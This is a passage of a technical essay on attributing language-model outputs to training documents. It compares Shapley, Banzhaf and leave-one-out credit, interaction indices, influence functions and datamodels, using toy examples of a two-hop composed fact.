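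Suppose one encyclopedia owns all nine birthplace pages in version III. Its Shapley share is 1/10 if we treat each page as a contributor and 1/2 if we treat each owner as one. The argument about the river seems to favour counting pages, since ownership has no effect on what the model learned. But the encyclopedia's publisher could fairly reply that it supplied one of the two necessary facts and shouldn't lose money for stating it nine times.

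People who agree on the parties may still disagree on the outcome function. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, note that Shapley and Banzhaf values depend on how models perform when trained on very small subsets, where the usual training method may not work at all. They found that one software package ignored groups of fewer than five examples by default. In version IV, a similar rule with a threshold of two would count page d alone as no training. Page d would then need another page, as the others do, and its Shapley value would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Diehl and Wilson show that someone acting in bad faith can search through such defensible choices for one that favours particular contributors. The leave-one-out score can't be manipulated in this particular way because it uses only the full set and the sets that lack one document.

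### Which rule gives good incentives?

Lando and Schweizer compared rules by how they would affect polluters' behaviour. In the example with 100 dead fish, two polluting firms that each owe 30 under the but-for test will keep polluting rather than spend 49 on prevention. If neither firm pollutes, neither has reason to start, because a firm that polluted alone would owe 70. The test can therefore lead to a good or a bad outcome, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

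The Shapley value removes the bad outcome. When both firms pollute, each owes 50, the average of the 70 fish it would kill alone and the 30 it adds to the other's 70, so spending 49 on prevention is cheaper. Lando and Schweizer prove that if polluters together always pay for at least the whole increase in harm, every stable outcome minimises the combined cost of precautions and harm. Liability under the NESS test also achieves this, because the victim can recover every loss that negligence caused. The but-for test also works when each party adds at least as much harm when the other is acting as it would alone, as with the two necessary pages in version I.

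They prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test partly for its fairness axioms and partly because it can handle acts that offset each other. In one example, a doctor negligently prescribes a drug that would kill a patient, and a nurse negligently fails to give it. The untreated patient survives in worse health. If death counts as a loss of 10 and poor health as a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley value is 5 and the nurse's is −4, which add up to the actual loss of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse is instead liable for the patient's poor health and the doctor for nothing. Similarly, a training document can have a negative share if it tends to make the model's answer worse.

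We can't directly apply these results to paying for web pages. Lando and Schweizer studied negligence, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, however large its share would otherwise have been. They set aside the possible drawbacks of defining causation too broadly, including its effect on how much of an activity people undertake. A broad rule for payments would affect how many pages people write. Suppose someone considers publishing a tenth page about Tom Holt's birthplace in version III. The model would gain nothing, but under the Shapley value the new page would still receive 1/110 of each pound the answer earned. Under the leave-one-out score it would receive nothing, which is the right incentive for that decision, but in version II nobody would be paid under that score.

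### Copying a page

Dividing credit by Shapley value can reward copying. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers with identical data, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. If one seller lists the same data twice, each of the three listings gets 1/3, so that seller receives 2/3. The paper concludes that Shapley's axioms are inadequate for goods that people can copy freely, and it adds robustness to copying as a requirement.

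Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied the problem more generally. They assume diminishing returns, so a document never adds more to a set than it adds to a smaller part of that set. Copying a document can then raise its owner's total credit under the Shapley value, but not under the Banzhaf value or the leave-one-out score.

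Composed facts break the assumption, because a marriage page adds no value alone but adds the full value once a birthplace page is present. Copying therefore lowers the owner's share, which it doesn't do in the simple marketplace. If the owner of b in version I publishes a copy, the marriage page becomes the scarce one. Its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the total share of b's owner falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

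In version II, the owner of a₁ competes with a₂ for the credit that goes to the marriage hop, while the hop as a whole competes with the birthplace hop. Copying a₁ helps in one competition and hurts in the other:

| Copies of a₁ added | Share of the marriage hop | Share of a₁'s owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.229 |

Compared with making no copies, one copy of a₁ slightly raises its owner's share of the credit, two leave it unchanged, and three lower it. Dividing credit by hop first removes this limit on the gain from copying. The marriage hop keeps its 1/2 however many pages it has, so the share of a₁'s owner rises to 1/3 with one copy and approaches 1/2 with many.

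Under the Banzhaf value, one copy of a₁ leaves its owner with the same total of 3/8, because each of the two identical pages gets half of a₁'s original value. Further copies reduce that total toward 0. Copying still hurts the owner of a₂, whose value falls from 3/8 to 3/16 after the first copy. Any real payment would also require scaling the values to add up to the money available, and with that scaling, one copy raises the share of a₁'s owner from 25% to 26%.

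If credit were divided by owner instead of by page, owners would gain no extra credit by openly copying their pages, since each would get one share however many pages they published. An owner could get around this by publishing the copies under other names, which is the manipulation Han and colleagues had in mind.

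## What does an interaction term say about a pair of documents?

Two pages get a Shapley value of 1/2 each whether the model needs both or either one would do. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare what two pages do together with what each does alone. The standard measure is the second difference. For pages i and j, it is

v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither).

The second difference is 0 if adding j raises the score by the same amount whether or not i is present. In version I it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For two pages that each state the answer, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a positive value as synergy, a negative value as redundancy and 0 as independence. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only together.

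A real corpus contains documents besides the two pages. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) therefore defines the second difference in the presence of a background set T. All four scores then come from models that also trained on T, and the result for the same two pages can change when T changes.

### Splitting the outcome into terms

Before choosing a background, it helps to write v(S) as a sum with one term for each group of pages that S contains. Game theorists call the size of each term a Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it a Möbius coefficient. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe it as the extra worth of a group, meaning the group's own score minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Written out for a group A, it is

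m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B), summed over every subset B of A.

For a pair, this is just the second difference with an empty background. For version II, we can get all the terms by multiplying out the two brackets:

v(S) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁a₂b₁ − a₁a₂b₂ − a₁b₁b₂ − a₂b₁b₂ + a₁a₂b₁b₂

The four pair terms of +1 correspond to the four support sets. The triple terms of −1 correct for double counting. If S contains a₁, a₂ and b₁, two pair terms add 1 each, but the score can't exceed 1, so the term for all three pages subtracts 1. With all four pages, the total is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

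There is no term for a₁a₂, because two marriage pages can't produce the answer by themselves. The pair terms show that pages for different hops are needed together, but only the terms with three or more pages show that pages for the same hop can replace each other. Version III has 511 terms, and the largest involves all ten pages.

The values of single pages also come from the dividends. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the pages in its group. Page a₁ belongs to two pair terms, three triple terms and the quadruple term, so it gets 2 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/4. The curve for a₁ was 2p − 3p² + p³, and its coefficients, 2, −3 and 1, are the sums of the pair, triple and quadruple terms that include a₁. Heidari and colleagues prove that this holds for any outcome function. If v is additive, only the single-page terms remain, every curve is flat, and leave-one-out, Banzhaf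 and Shapley all give the same number.

We don't have to split the dividends equally. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that any non-negative shares that add up to 1 within each group will divide the whole outcome, and they find it unclear what the equal split means when explaining a model. Version IV expands to d + ab − abd. An equal split assigns a third of the last term to page d, which leaves it with 2/3. If we instead assign half of that term to d and a quarter each to a and b, their shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as when we grouped pages by route. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that many methods for assigning credit differ only in how they distribute these terms. People who disagree about credit can therefore agree on the terms, as long as they agree on v.

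### The same pair against different backgrounds

In version II, the second difference for a₁ and b₁ is (1 − a₂)(1 − b₂). It equals 1 if a₂ and b₂ are both missing and 0 otherwise, because a model that has a₂ or b₂ already has a substitute for one of the two pages. For a₁ and a₂, the second difference is −(b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂), which equals −1 if at least one birthplace page is present and 0 if neither is.

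Averaged over the four possible backgrounds, the interaction is +1/4 for pages that support different hops and −3/4 for pages that support the same hop. With the whole corpus present, the values are 0 and −1, respectively. The model composes the fact because a marriage page and a birthplace page complement each other, but an experimenter who removes pairs of pages from the full corpus would not detect this.

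Version III is a worse case, because the second difference is 0 for all 45 pairs when the other eight pages are present. The marriage page doesn't interact with any birthplace page, because eight other birthplace pages remain. Two birthplace pages don't interact with each other either, because seven others remain. Someone who removed each page and each pair of pages in turn would find that the marriage page mattered but would learn nothing about the birthplace.

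Experimenters usually describe removals rather than additions, which makes the sign easy to get backwards. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples generally have a larger effect as a group than the sum of their individual effects. When most of the corpus is present, this indicates redundancy rather than synergy. The two marriage pages in version II, for example, fit this description, and their second difference is −1. *GRASP* (2026) reaches a similar result from the mathematics of training, where the second difference is negative for examples that would change the model's parameters in similar directions.

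The complementarity reappears when we treat all the marriage pages as one unit and all the birthplace pages as another. In versions II and III, the second difference between the two units is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In version IV, it stays at 0 until we also remove page d from the background. As with joint removal, we have to know the hops, and any pages that bypass them, to set up the comparison.

### Three ways to average

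We can average the second difference over many backgrounds instead of choosing one. Suppose that each of the other pages is independently present with probability p. In version II, the expected second difference is then (1 − p)² for pages from different hops and −(2p − p²) for pages from the same hop. The Banzhaf interaction index is the expected second difference at p = 1/2, and the Shapley interaction index is its average over p from 0 to 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduced the Shapley-Taylor index, which averages over the same range but weights each value by 2(1 − p), so small backgrounds count for more.

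The Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices can also be described in terms of pages arriving in random order. For the Shapley index, the pair arrives together, and the background is every page that came before it. For the Shapley-Taylor index, the two pages arrive separately, and the background is only the pages that came before both.

| Version | Pair | Nothing else present | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley | Banzhaf | Everything else present |
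|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Different hops | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| II | Same hop | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 | −3/4 | −1 |
| III | a and one birthplace page | 1 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 0 |
| III | Two birthplace pages | 0 | −1/45 | −1/72 | −1/256 | 0 |
| IV | a and b | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| IV | d and either a or b | 0 | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The Shapley-Taylor numbers add up to the value of the full set of pages. In version II, the single pages get 0, the four pairs from different hops get 1/2 each and the two pairs from the same hop get −1/2 each, for a total of 1. The other two indices don't have this property. In version I, the two Shapley values already add up to 1, and the interaction index adds another 1 for the same answer.

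Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the number of things that must be combined. For a five-hop fact with one page per hop, the Shapley index gives each of the ten pairs 1/4, which adds up to 2.5 for a single answer. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/10, which adds up to 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other objection concerns majority voting. Suppose there are three passing mentions of Tom's birthplace, any two of which are enough for the model to learn it, and the marriage page is always present. If the third mention is missing, the other two interact at +1, because the model needs both. If the third is present, they interact at −1, because either one is enough. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices average these to 0, the same value they would give mentions that never interact. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the 0 unintuitive.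 It is misleading as a description of the mentions, but it is a correct average of two opposite effects. Reporting +1 and −1 separately would be better than reporting 0 or 1/3.

Tsai and colleagues criticise the Shapley-Taylor index for favouring the largest groups it covers at the expense of smaller ones. When the calculation stops at pairs, the index measures each page only against an empty background, so every page in version II gets 0. Tsai and colleagues instead propose choosing the numbers for single pages and pairs so that their sums fit v as closely as possible over all subsets. These numbers also add up to the total, but like those of the other three indices, they depend on how we weight subsets of different sizes.

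### The same pair on different scales

So far the score has been 1 for "Leeds" and 0 for anything else. We could instead record the probability the model gives to "Leeds". Suppose this is 0.81 after training on both pages, 0.09 after training on either one alone, and 0.01 after training on neither.

| Scale | Neither page | One page | Both pages | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
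| Probability | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.31 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 0 |

The first row assumes that the model always gives its most likely answer and that some other city is more likely than Leeds when Leeds has only 9%. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. All four rows describe the same models, yet the interaction is as large as it can be in the first row and exactly 0 in the last.

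Most attribution methods use the scale in the last row. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* calls the change in test loss a natural ground truth, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) looks for pairs whose joint effect on that loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. A language model's loss on an answer is normally the answer's negative log-probability. Heidari and colleagues also scored their small models by the log-probability of the right final answer.

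The 0 comes from the way the probabilities of the two hops multiply. We can get these probabilities from a model that goes from Ana to Tom and then from Tom to Leeds, if each step succeeds with probability 0.9 when its page is in the training data and 0.1 when it isn't. The probability that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with both pages, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with one, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with neither. Adding the marriage page multiplies the probability by nine whether or not the birthplace page is there. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on the log scale the contributions of the two hops add, and a model that follows the chain perfectly has no interaction between them.

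Measured in log-probability, version II would still have an interaction between copies. If a second marriage page adds nothing once the model has the first, the second difference between the two pages is −log 9, or about −2.2. A log-probability experiment could therefore detect the redundancy but miss the composition, because the interaction between hops would be 0. That 0 would have the advantage of not depending on the background.

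Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. Suppose the birthplace page alone doesn't change the probability of "Leeds", but raises it when the marriage page is present. The second difference is then positive on any scale that gives higher numbers to higher probabilities. The interaction disappeared in the last row only because each page alone raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.09. All four scores are therefore worth reporting, not only the second difference.

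### Statistical and mechanistic interaction

Epidemiologists argued about the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, explain that a statistical interaction is a departure from additivity in a regression model, which the analyst has to correct with a product term. Whether the model needs that term depends on the scale of the regression. Many people instead wanted to know whether two exposures work together to cause a disease.

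In their example, lung cancer affects 1 in 1,000 people with neither exposure, 5 in 1,000 exposed only to asbestos, 10 in 1,000 who only smoke and 35 in 1,000 with both. Adding the separate effects to the background risk gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 in 1,000, which is 21 fewer than the actual 35. On a ratio scale, asbestos multiplies the risk by 5 and smoking by 10, which gives 50 in 1,000, or 15 more than the actual 35. The interaction is therefore positive in risk and negative in log-risk.

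If neither exposure ever prevents cancer or blocks the other's effect, the 21 extra cases are people who became ill because they had both exposures. Removing either exposure would prevent all 21, so leave-one-out scores would count them twice, just as they count the answer twice in version I.

Berzuini and Dawid (2013), in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, tried to define working together in a way that doesn't depend on the regression scale. They start from what it would mean for two causes to act separately. Two bowlers each throw a ball at their own pin, and we record a success if at least one pin falls. If neither bowler's chances depend on the other's ball, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities of failing. Allowing for some successes without either cause, the rule is

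fail(both) = fail(i only) × fail(j only) / fail(neither).

Two causes interact mechanistically if failure with both present is less likely than it would be if they acted separately. If the two pages acted separately, the probability of failure would be 0.91 × 0.91 / 0.99, or about 0.84, and the model would answer "Leeds" about 16% of the time. It actually does so 81% of the time. By this standard the pages interact, even though their interaction in log-probability is 0.

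Berzuini and Dawid also prove that a positive second difference in probability implies mechanistic interaction, as long as neither cause ever makes the outcome less likely. The bowlers illustrate why. A second independent chance helps only when the first has failed, so two such chances together never raise the probability by more than the sum of what each adds alone. Most of the paper's other conditions deal with data that nobody controlled, such as medical records, so they matter less in a retraining experiment, where the researcher decides which pages to include.

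The converse does not hold, because two pages can interact mechanistically even when the second difference is negative. If a model gives the answer half the time after training on either page alone, never after training on neither, and 90% of the time after training on both, the second difference is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1. But if the pages acted separately, the model would give the answer only 75% of the time after training on both, so there is mechanistic interaction.

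### Choosing a scale on principle

Pearce and Greenland recount an argument for using plain risk in public health and personal decisions, where costs usually depend on how many people fall ill, so 21 extra cases cost the same whatever the starting risk was. By the same argument, plain probability is the better scale for documents when somebody pays for each correct answer or wants to know how many users will receive a private fact. A rise from 0.09 to 0.81 then matters nine times as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.09, although the two rises are equal in log-probability.

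Log-probability is also a principled choice, because the interaction term is 0 when each hop contributes its own factor to the probability. A nonzero term would show that the pages do something other than supply separate steps of a chain. This is useful to someone who already believes the model composes and wants to check how. It is a poor test of whether the model composes at all, because the expected result is 0, the same as for the marriage page and an unrelated page such as a soup recipe.

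Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that choosing the value function matters more than choosing the rule for dividing credit, since no rule can correct a badly chosen function. The two pages support this, because Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor all give the same result for version I, while changing the scale changes the interaction from 1 to 0.

### From a sign to a composed fact

Once we have chosen to measure the interaction in probability and fixed a background, a positive term is good evidence that two pages did more than give the model separate chances of answering, but it isn't evidence of two hops. Suppose one page calls Ana's spouse a Yorkshireman and another says he comes from a big city. The odds of "Leeds" start at 1 to 99, and each clue multiplies them by ten. The probability is about 0.09 with one clue and 0.50 with both, so the second difference is about 0.33. The pages pass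 Berzuini and Dawid's test, even though the model can reach the answer without identifying the spouse.

Two passing mentions of the birthplace also interact positively if the model needs both to learn it, although they supply the same hop. So do the marriage page and the text that teaches a model to combine facts. A positive interaction therefore doesn't show what each document contributes. Pearce and Greenland make the same point about disease. Smoking might start a cancer decades before asbestos advances it, or the order might be reversed, and the counts of cases could be the same.

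A negative term means that one page makes the other less useful, but the two can still have different content. In version IV, with everything else present, pages a and d interact at −1, as two copies of the marriage page do, even though a gives only the marriage and d gives only the city.

Zero is the hardest result to interpret, because v is an average over seeds. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people in which one falls ill after either of two exposures and the other only after both. Half the group falls ill after either exposure alone and everyone does after both, so the average effects are additive. The averages would be the same if each person responded to a different one of the two exposures. Similarly, two pages could have a second difference of 0 because they are substitutes under one seed and complements under another. Comparing the scores seed by seed would reveal this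 if each model gave a definite right or wrong answer.

We can learn more from the signs by looking at several pairs together. In version II, the interaction averaged over backgrounds is negative for a₁ with a₂ and for b₁ with b₂, and positive for the other four pairs. We could use these signs to sort the pages into two hops without reading the pages. The same method leads to a contradiction in version IV. Page d has a negative interaction with both a and b, so it would have to share a hop with each, but a and b have a positive interaction, which puts them in different hops. This means the pages don't form a single chain, but we would have to read page d to learn that it states the answer outright.

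## How well can joint effects be estimated in real models?

So far we have calculated interactions from formulas we wrote ourselves. Nobody has such a formula for a real model, and each value of v(S) takes at least one training run to find. Researchers therefore estimate v from a limited number of runs, or from one finished model. The most common methods give each document one fixed score, and no list of fixed scores can describe a fact that needs two documents together. Methods that allow for joint effects improved a lot in 2026, but the largest gains come from an experiment with only 24 groups of documents.

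### Influence functions: scores from one finished model

An influence function estimates how a model would have changed if some documents had been left out of training. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues derive it in steps that we can follow for a model trained on N documents:

1. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, so each document's loss has a weight of 1/N. Leaving out a group S means lowering the weight of its documents from 1/N to 0.
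2. Suppose we lower the weight only slightly. The slope of the total loss was 0 at the old minimum and must be 0 at the new one, which tells us how far the parameters move.
3. The size of that move depends on two things. One is gᵢ, the gradient of document i's loss, meaning how that loss changes as each parameter changes. The other is H, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. If we extrapolate in a straight line from the slight change to full removal, the parameters move by (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, where the sum covers the documents in S.
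4. We then multiply by ∇f, the gradient of whatever we care about, such as the model's loss on the question about Ana Reyes's spouse.

The result is

effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

S affects this formula only through a sum, so the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the straight-line extrapolation and isn't a property of actual retraining.

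For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Step 2 also assumes that training ends at an exact minimum, which large models rarely reach.

### Linear datamodels: scores from many training runs

A linear datamodel doesn't need gradients. Researchers draw many random subsets of the documents, including each document with probability p, and train a model on each subset. They then look for the constant and the per-document scores θᵢ that make

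θ₀ + Σ θᵢ (summed over the documents in the subset)

as close as possible to the measured results, usually by least squares.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best θᵢ is the average effect of adding document i when each of the other documents is present with probability p. This average is the height of the curve we used to compare rules for dividing credit. At p = 1/2, the scores are therefore Banzhaf values.

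We can work out the best fit by hand for two small cases. If the answer needs both a and b, as in version I, the best linear datamodel at p = 1/2 is −1/4 + a/2 + b/2. If either page alone is enough, the best fit is 1/4 + a/2 + b/2.

| Pages present | Both necessary: true v | Both necessary: prediction | Either will do: true v | Either will do: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
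| One | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25. The page scores are 1/2 in both cases and only the constant differs, but lists of the most influential documents don't include it.

Adding scores also fails for Version II. All four pages have the same score, so any sum gives the same prediction for all six pairs of pages, although four of the pairs produce the answer and two don't. Heidari and colleagues use this function to show that even perfect Shapley values can be useless for predicting what a subset will do. On their task with eight groups, the predictions of a kernel datamodel, which can represent joint effects, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true results. When they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added those values up, the correlation fell to 0.39.

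The problem is reusing the scores. If we delete a₂, retrain and calculate new influence scores, a₁ can get a high score. But that requires a new training run for every background we want to consider.

How well a linear datamodel fits also depends on the scale. One fitted to log-probability could describe version I perfectly if the two hops don't interact on that scale, but it would still miss the redundancy in version II.

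### Why summed scores seemed to work

Early tests on groups of training examples were encouraging. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and predicted each group's effect by adding up the influence scores of its examples. They tried to make this prediction fail by choosing examples that resembled each other or that all had a strong influence. The summed scores ranked the groups' effects almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 across the outcomes they measured, but the predicted sizes of the effects were often far off, and usually too small.

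Their analysis of identical copies helps explain the underestimate. If we remove k copies of one example, the effect is roughly

predicted effect / (1 − kc),

where kc is, loosely, the share of the model's information in that direction that the copies supply. If they supply a tenth of it, the prediction is about 10% too low. If they supply nine tenths, the real effect is ten times the prediction. The sum therefore does worst when a group contains nearly all the evidence for something, as a removal set does. In version II, the two marriage pages are exactly such a group.

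Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which influence scores had the wrong sign compared with a more accurate approximation. They left open whether the good rankings would carry over to neural networks. Logistic regression only adds up weighted features, so it cannot use one fact to look up another.

Saunshi and colleagues developed a way to measure how much a linear datamodel misses without fitting one. They train pairs of models on overlapping random subsets, multiply the two results and average the products. As the overlap parameter ρ changes, the average follows

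h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

Here B₀ comes from the average result, B₁ from the separate effects of single documents, B₂ from pairs, and so on. A linear datamodel captures only B₀ and B₁. Measuring h at a few values of ρ is enough to estimate the rest, and the number of training runs needed depends on the accuracy we want, not on the number of documents. Fitting the datamodel itself can require runs in proportion to the number of documents, and the original datamodel experiments used around a million trained networks.

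When Saunshi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 test examples, the missing part was below 10% of the total for almost half of them. This is weak evidence of a good fit because the total includes B₀, so an example that nearly every model gets right will easily fall below 10%. Only the variation between subsets gives information about the documents, and for version II at p = 1/2, the missing part is 43% of that variation, compared with 19% of the total. The fit was also worst for examples on which the models were undecided.

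Saunshi and colleagues give an example in which summing separate effects fails badly. Suppose Tom Holt's birthplace appears in 21 passing mentions, the model needs any 11 of them to learn it, and each is present with probability 0.9. One mention matters only if exactly ten of the other 20 are present, which almost never happens. The 21 separate effects therefore add up to about 0.0001, but removing all 21 mentions together almost always makes the model lose the answer. In a smoother version, the effects become exactly additive if we measure log-odds instead of probability. They suspect that this is one reason linear datamodels have worked well, since researchers usually fit them to a similar quantity.

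### Adding a term for every pair

Heo and colleagues keep the influence function but replace one of its straight lines with a curve. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ be the parameter shift for document i, and let u_S be the sum of these shifts over the group. Their estimate of the rise in the loss f when S is removed is

(1/N) ∇fᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S,

where H_f describes how f curves. The first part is the ordinary influence function. If we multiply out the second part, we get a term for each pair of documents:

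κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ.

A positive κ means the two documents push the model in similar directions, so removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate scores. In terms of v, this is a negative second difference, or redundancy. A κ near 0 means they push in unrelated directions. A negative κ means they complement each other. In image classification, this happens with similar pictures that have different labels, such as two easily confused digits, because together they help the model learn the boundary between the labels.

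This correction is much better suited to redundancy than to composition. If f curves upwards in every direction, the added part is never negative, so it can only raise the estimated damage. Version II needs a higher estimate because the separate scores add up to too little. In version I they add up to 2 when the true loss is 1, so raising the estimate makes it worse. There is also no obvious reason for κ to be negative for a marriage page and a birthplace page, since they aren't two similar examples with different labels. In version III, even perfectly accurate pair terms would all be 0 with the full corpus present.

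Heo and colleagues tested the method by retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. For each combination they removed 50 groups, most containing 400 examples. Each group consisted of a random example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the real effect in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary influence function's. But we would expect near neighbours to be redundant, so we can conclude little from these results about documents that have an effect only in combination.

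An earlier correction, introduced in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019), keeps more detail about how the parameters respond to changes in the documents' weights, while Heo and colleagues' correction keeps more detail about how the loss responds to the parameters. The older correction improved on ordinary influence functions for random groups in logistic regression. In the six newer comparisons, its results were unstable, and combining it with the new pair terms either made no real difference or made the results much worse. Heo and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a small change in the document weights can lead a neural network's training to quite different parameters, so an approximation fitted at one point is a poor guide to what happens further away. Their own correction is also easier to interpret because it splits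 into pairs, which the older one doesn't.

To try the method on a language model, they used it to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. For each of seven tasks, they picked 5% of the pool, one example at a time, penalizing examples that duplicated the effect of those already chosen.

| Selection method | School maths (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD) | Average of seven tasks |
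|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Influence without pair terms | 19.4 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Influence with pair terms | 52.7 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The method was best on five of the seven tasks and beat random choice on all seven when it included pair terms. Without pair terms, it did worse than random choice on average, probably because the highest-scoring examples were too similar. On school maths, picking examples that resembled the test questions worked better than the method, with a score of 58.4.

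The method keeps a running total of H_f u_S and compares each candidate with it, so it doesn't have to list the pool's roughly 36 billion pairs. This took about 50 seconds per task, which makes pair terms practical at the scale of a fine-tuning dataset. But the researchers checked the chosen set as a whole, not the effect of each pair, so we don't know whether any particular κ is accurate.

### Predicting from similar subsets

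Another approach is to predict the result for a subset from the results for subsets like it. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, measure similarity with

exp(−γ × number of units on which the two subsets differ),

where the units are whole training tasks and γ controls how quickly similarity falls. The prediction is a weighted combination of the measured results. Because it isn't a sum of fixed scores, it can represent synergy and redundancy of any order.

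Using gradients to approximate what each subset would have produced also avoids most of the retraining. The approximation's average error was between 0.4% and 2.4% on four kinds of task, and it has been used with language models of up to 34 billion parameters. On small models learning modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock), the kernel's prediction error was 1.5, compared with 4.6 for a linear datamodel.

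Their main result is a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out scores than earlier methods. Those scores are an odd target for composed facts, since a method could match them perfectly in version II by giving every page 0. The similarity measure also has a drawback. Swapping a₁ for a₂ changes nothing in version II, while swapping a₁ for a soup recipe can lose the answer, but the kernel treats these as equally large changes and has to learn the difference from the data. Zhang and colleagues also prove that linear datamodels and influence functions give nearly the same scores when interactions are close to 0, so agreement between those two methods could serve as a rough sign that interactions are small.

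### Storing interactions as products

Heidari and colleagues start from the shape of the formula. If we list v for every subset of d documents, we get a table with 2ᵈ entries, which mathematicians treat as a tensor with one yes-or-no dimension per document. Often a short sum of products can reproduce the whole table:

v(S) = Σ (α₁ + β₁z₁)(α₂ + β₂z₂)…(α_d + β_d z_d),

where z is 1 if a document is present and 0 if not, and each product has its own α's and β's. The smallest number of products that works is the tensor's rank. A sum of R products takes 2dR numbers to store, however many documents interact.

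Composed facts fit this form well. Version III is a − a(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − b₉), which has only two products but expands to 511 terms. Version IV is d + (1 − d)ab, which also has two products.

| Version | Interaction terms | Most pages in one term | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| II | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| III | 511 | 10 | 2 |
| IV | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For facts that follow the general rule of versions I to III, Heidari and colleagues prove that the number of products is 2 raised to the number of hops with more than one page. A hop with a single page doesn't increase the number of products, and a hop with 900 pages increases it no more than a hop with two. A method that includes only pairs, or only pairs and triples, leaves out most of version III no matter how much data it gets.

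Five redundant hops would take 32 products. A different layout, called a tensor train, avoids this growth by going through the documents in order and carrying a few numbers from each to the next. If the pages for each hop are next to each other, two numbers are enough, however many hops there are. Roughly, they record whether all the earlier hops have a page and whether the current one does.

In the main test, the facts were additions that wrap around at 31, and each question chained three of them. Each question depended on two removable relations, each taught by three of the 24 groups of training examples. Training data that was always present taught the third relation. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on each of up to 1,024 random subsets, fitted the datamodels to the results, and tested them on 256 other subsets. In the middle columns, an error of 1 is no better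 than always predicting the average.

| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| All pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| All pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Selected terms of up to three | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

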